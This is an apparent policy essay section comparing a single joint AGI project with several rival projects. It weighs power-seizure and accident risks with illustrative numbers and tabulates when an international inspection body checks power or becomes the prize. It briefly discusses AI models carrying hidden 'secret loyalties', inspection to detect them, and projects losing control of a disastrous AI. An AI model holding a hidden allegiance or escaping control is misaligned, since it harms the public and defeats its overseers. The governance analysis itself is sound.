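The best argument for a monopoly is that it ends the race. A project without competitors could delay a model for a year to test it without risking its market to a rival. But the same monopoly would give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Two of them, Hadshar and Davidson, argued in a 2024 essay that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power.

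Having several AI projects makes an attempt to seize power more likely, but rivals may make it less likely to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the leaders of any one project try to seize power. If half of such attempts succeed when there is only one project and nobody can resist, the total risk is 2.5%. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one attempt rises to about 23%, but if rivals can defeat 95% of attempts, the total risk is only about 1.1%. With these numbers, five projects are safer than one as long as fewer than about 11% of attempts succeed.

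Having several AI projects instead of one can increase the risk of accidents. If each project has a 5% chance of losing control of a disastrous AI, five projects have a 23% chance of at least one such accident, and rivals may not be able to undo the damage. Racing could also raise each project's risk. People who fear accidents more than tyranny therefore have more reason to accept a single project.

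A joint project might not end the race. The Soviet bloc founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A coalition of democracies that banned everyone else from frontier training would have to enforce the ban against China. China would see the project as an American attempt at dominance, with some justification, since the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

### When an international body is a check and when it is the prize

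Refusing a global body makes good sense if it would own the most powerful AI and outlaw everyone else's. Refusing one that would only inspect makes much less sense, because the dangers of a coup or of one country gaining a lead in AI would remain.

| Condition | A check on power | The prize |
|---|---|---|
| What the body holds | Information about other people's AI | Frontier models and the chips to run them |
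| Whom it covers | Every frontier developer, including governments' own projects | Everyone except the strongest states |
| Who gets its findings | All members at the same time | Its director or the host government |
| Who controls it | Staff and votes spread among rival countries | One state or a small group |
| Who else can build AI | Several independent developers | Nobody |

The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. An agency that limited training everywhere but exempted American and Chinese military laboratories would protect the two leaders from competition, even if it owned no chips itself. Even an honest inspectorate can harm competition if only the largest companies can afford to comply with its rules.

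Inspection would be most useful against secret loyalties and exclusive access, because a plot that depends on secrecy is much harder to carry out when foreign experts can examine the training records. A leader could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. But expelling them would alert other governments and people inside the country while they might still be able to act. An auditor who reports only to the board would not alert either group.

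An agency that inspects AI models could gradually become dangerous itself. To look for a hidden loyalty in a model, inspectors need long and detailed access, and the simplest arrangement would be to give them a copy. An agency with a copy of every frontier model would soon be a better target than any single developer. It would be safer for inspectors to run their tests on the developer's computers and leave without the weights, although this would give the developer more chances to interfere.
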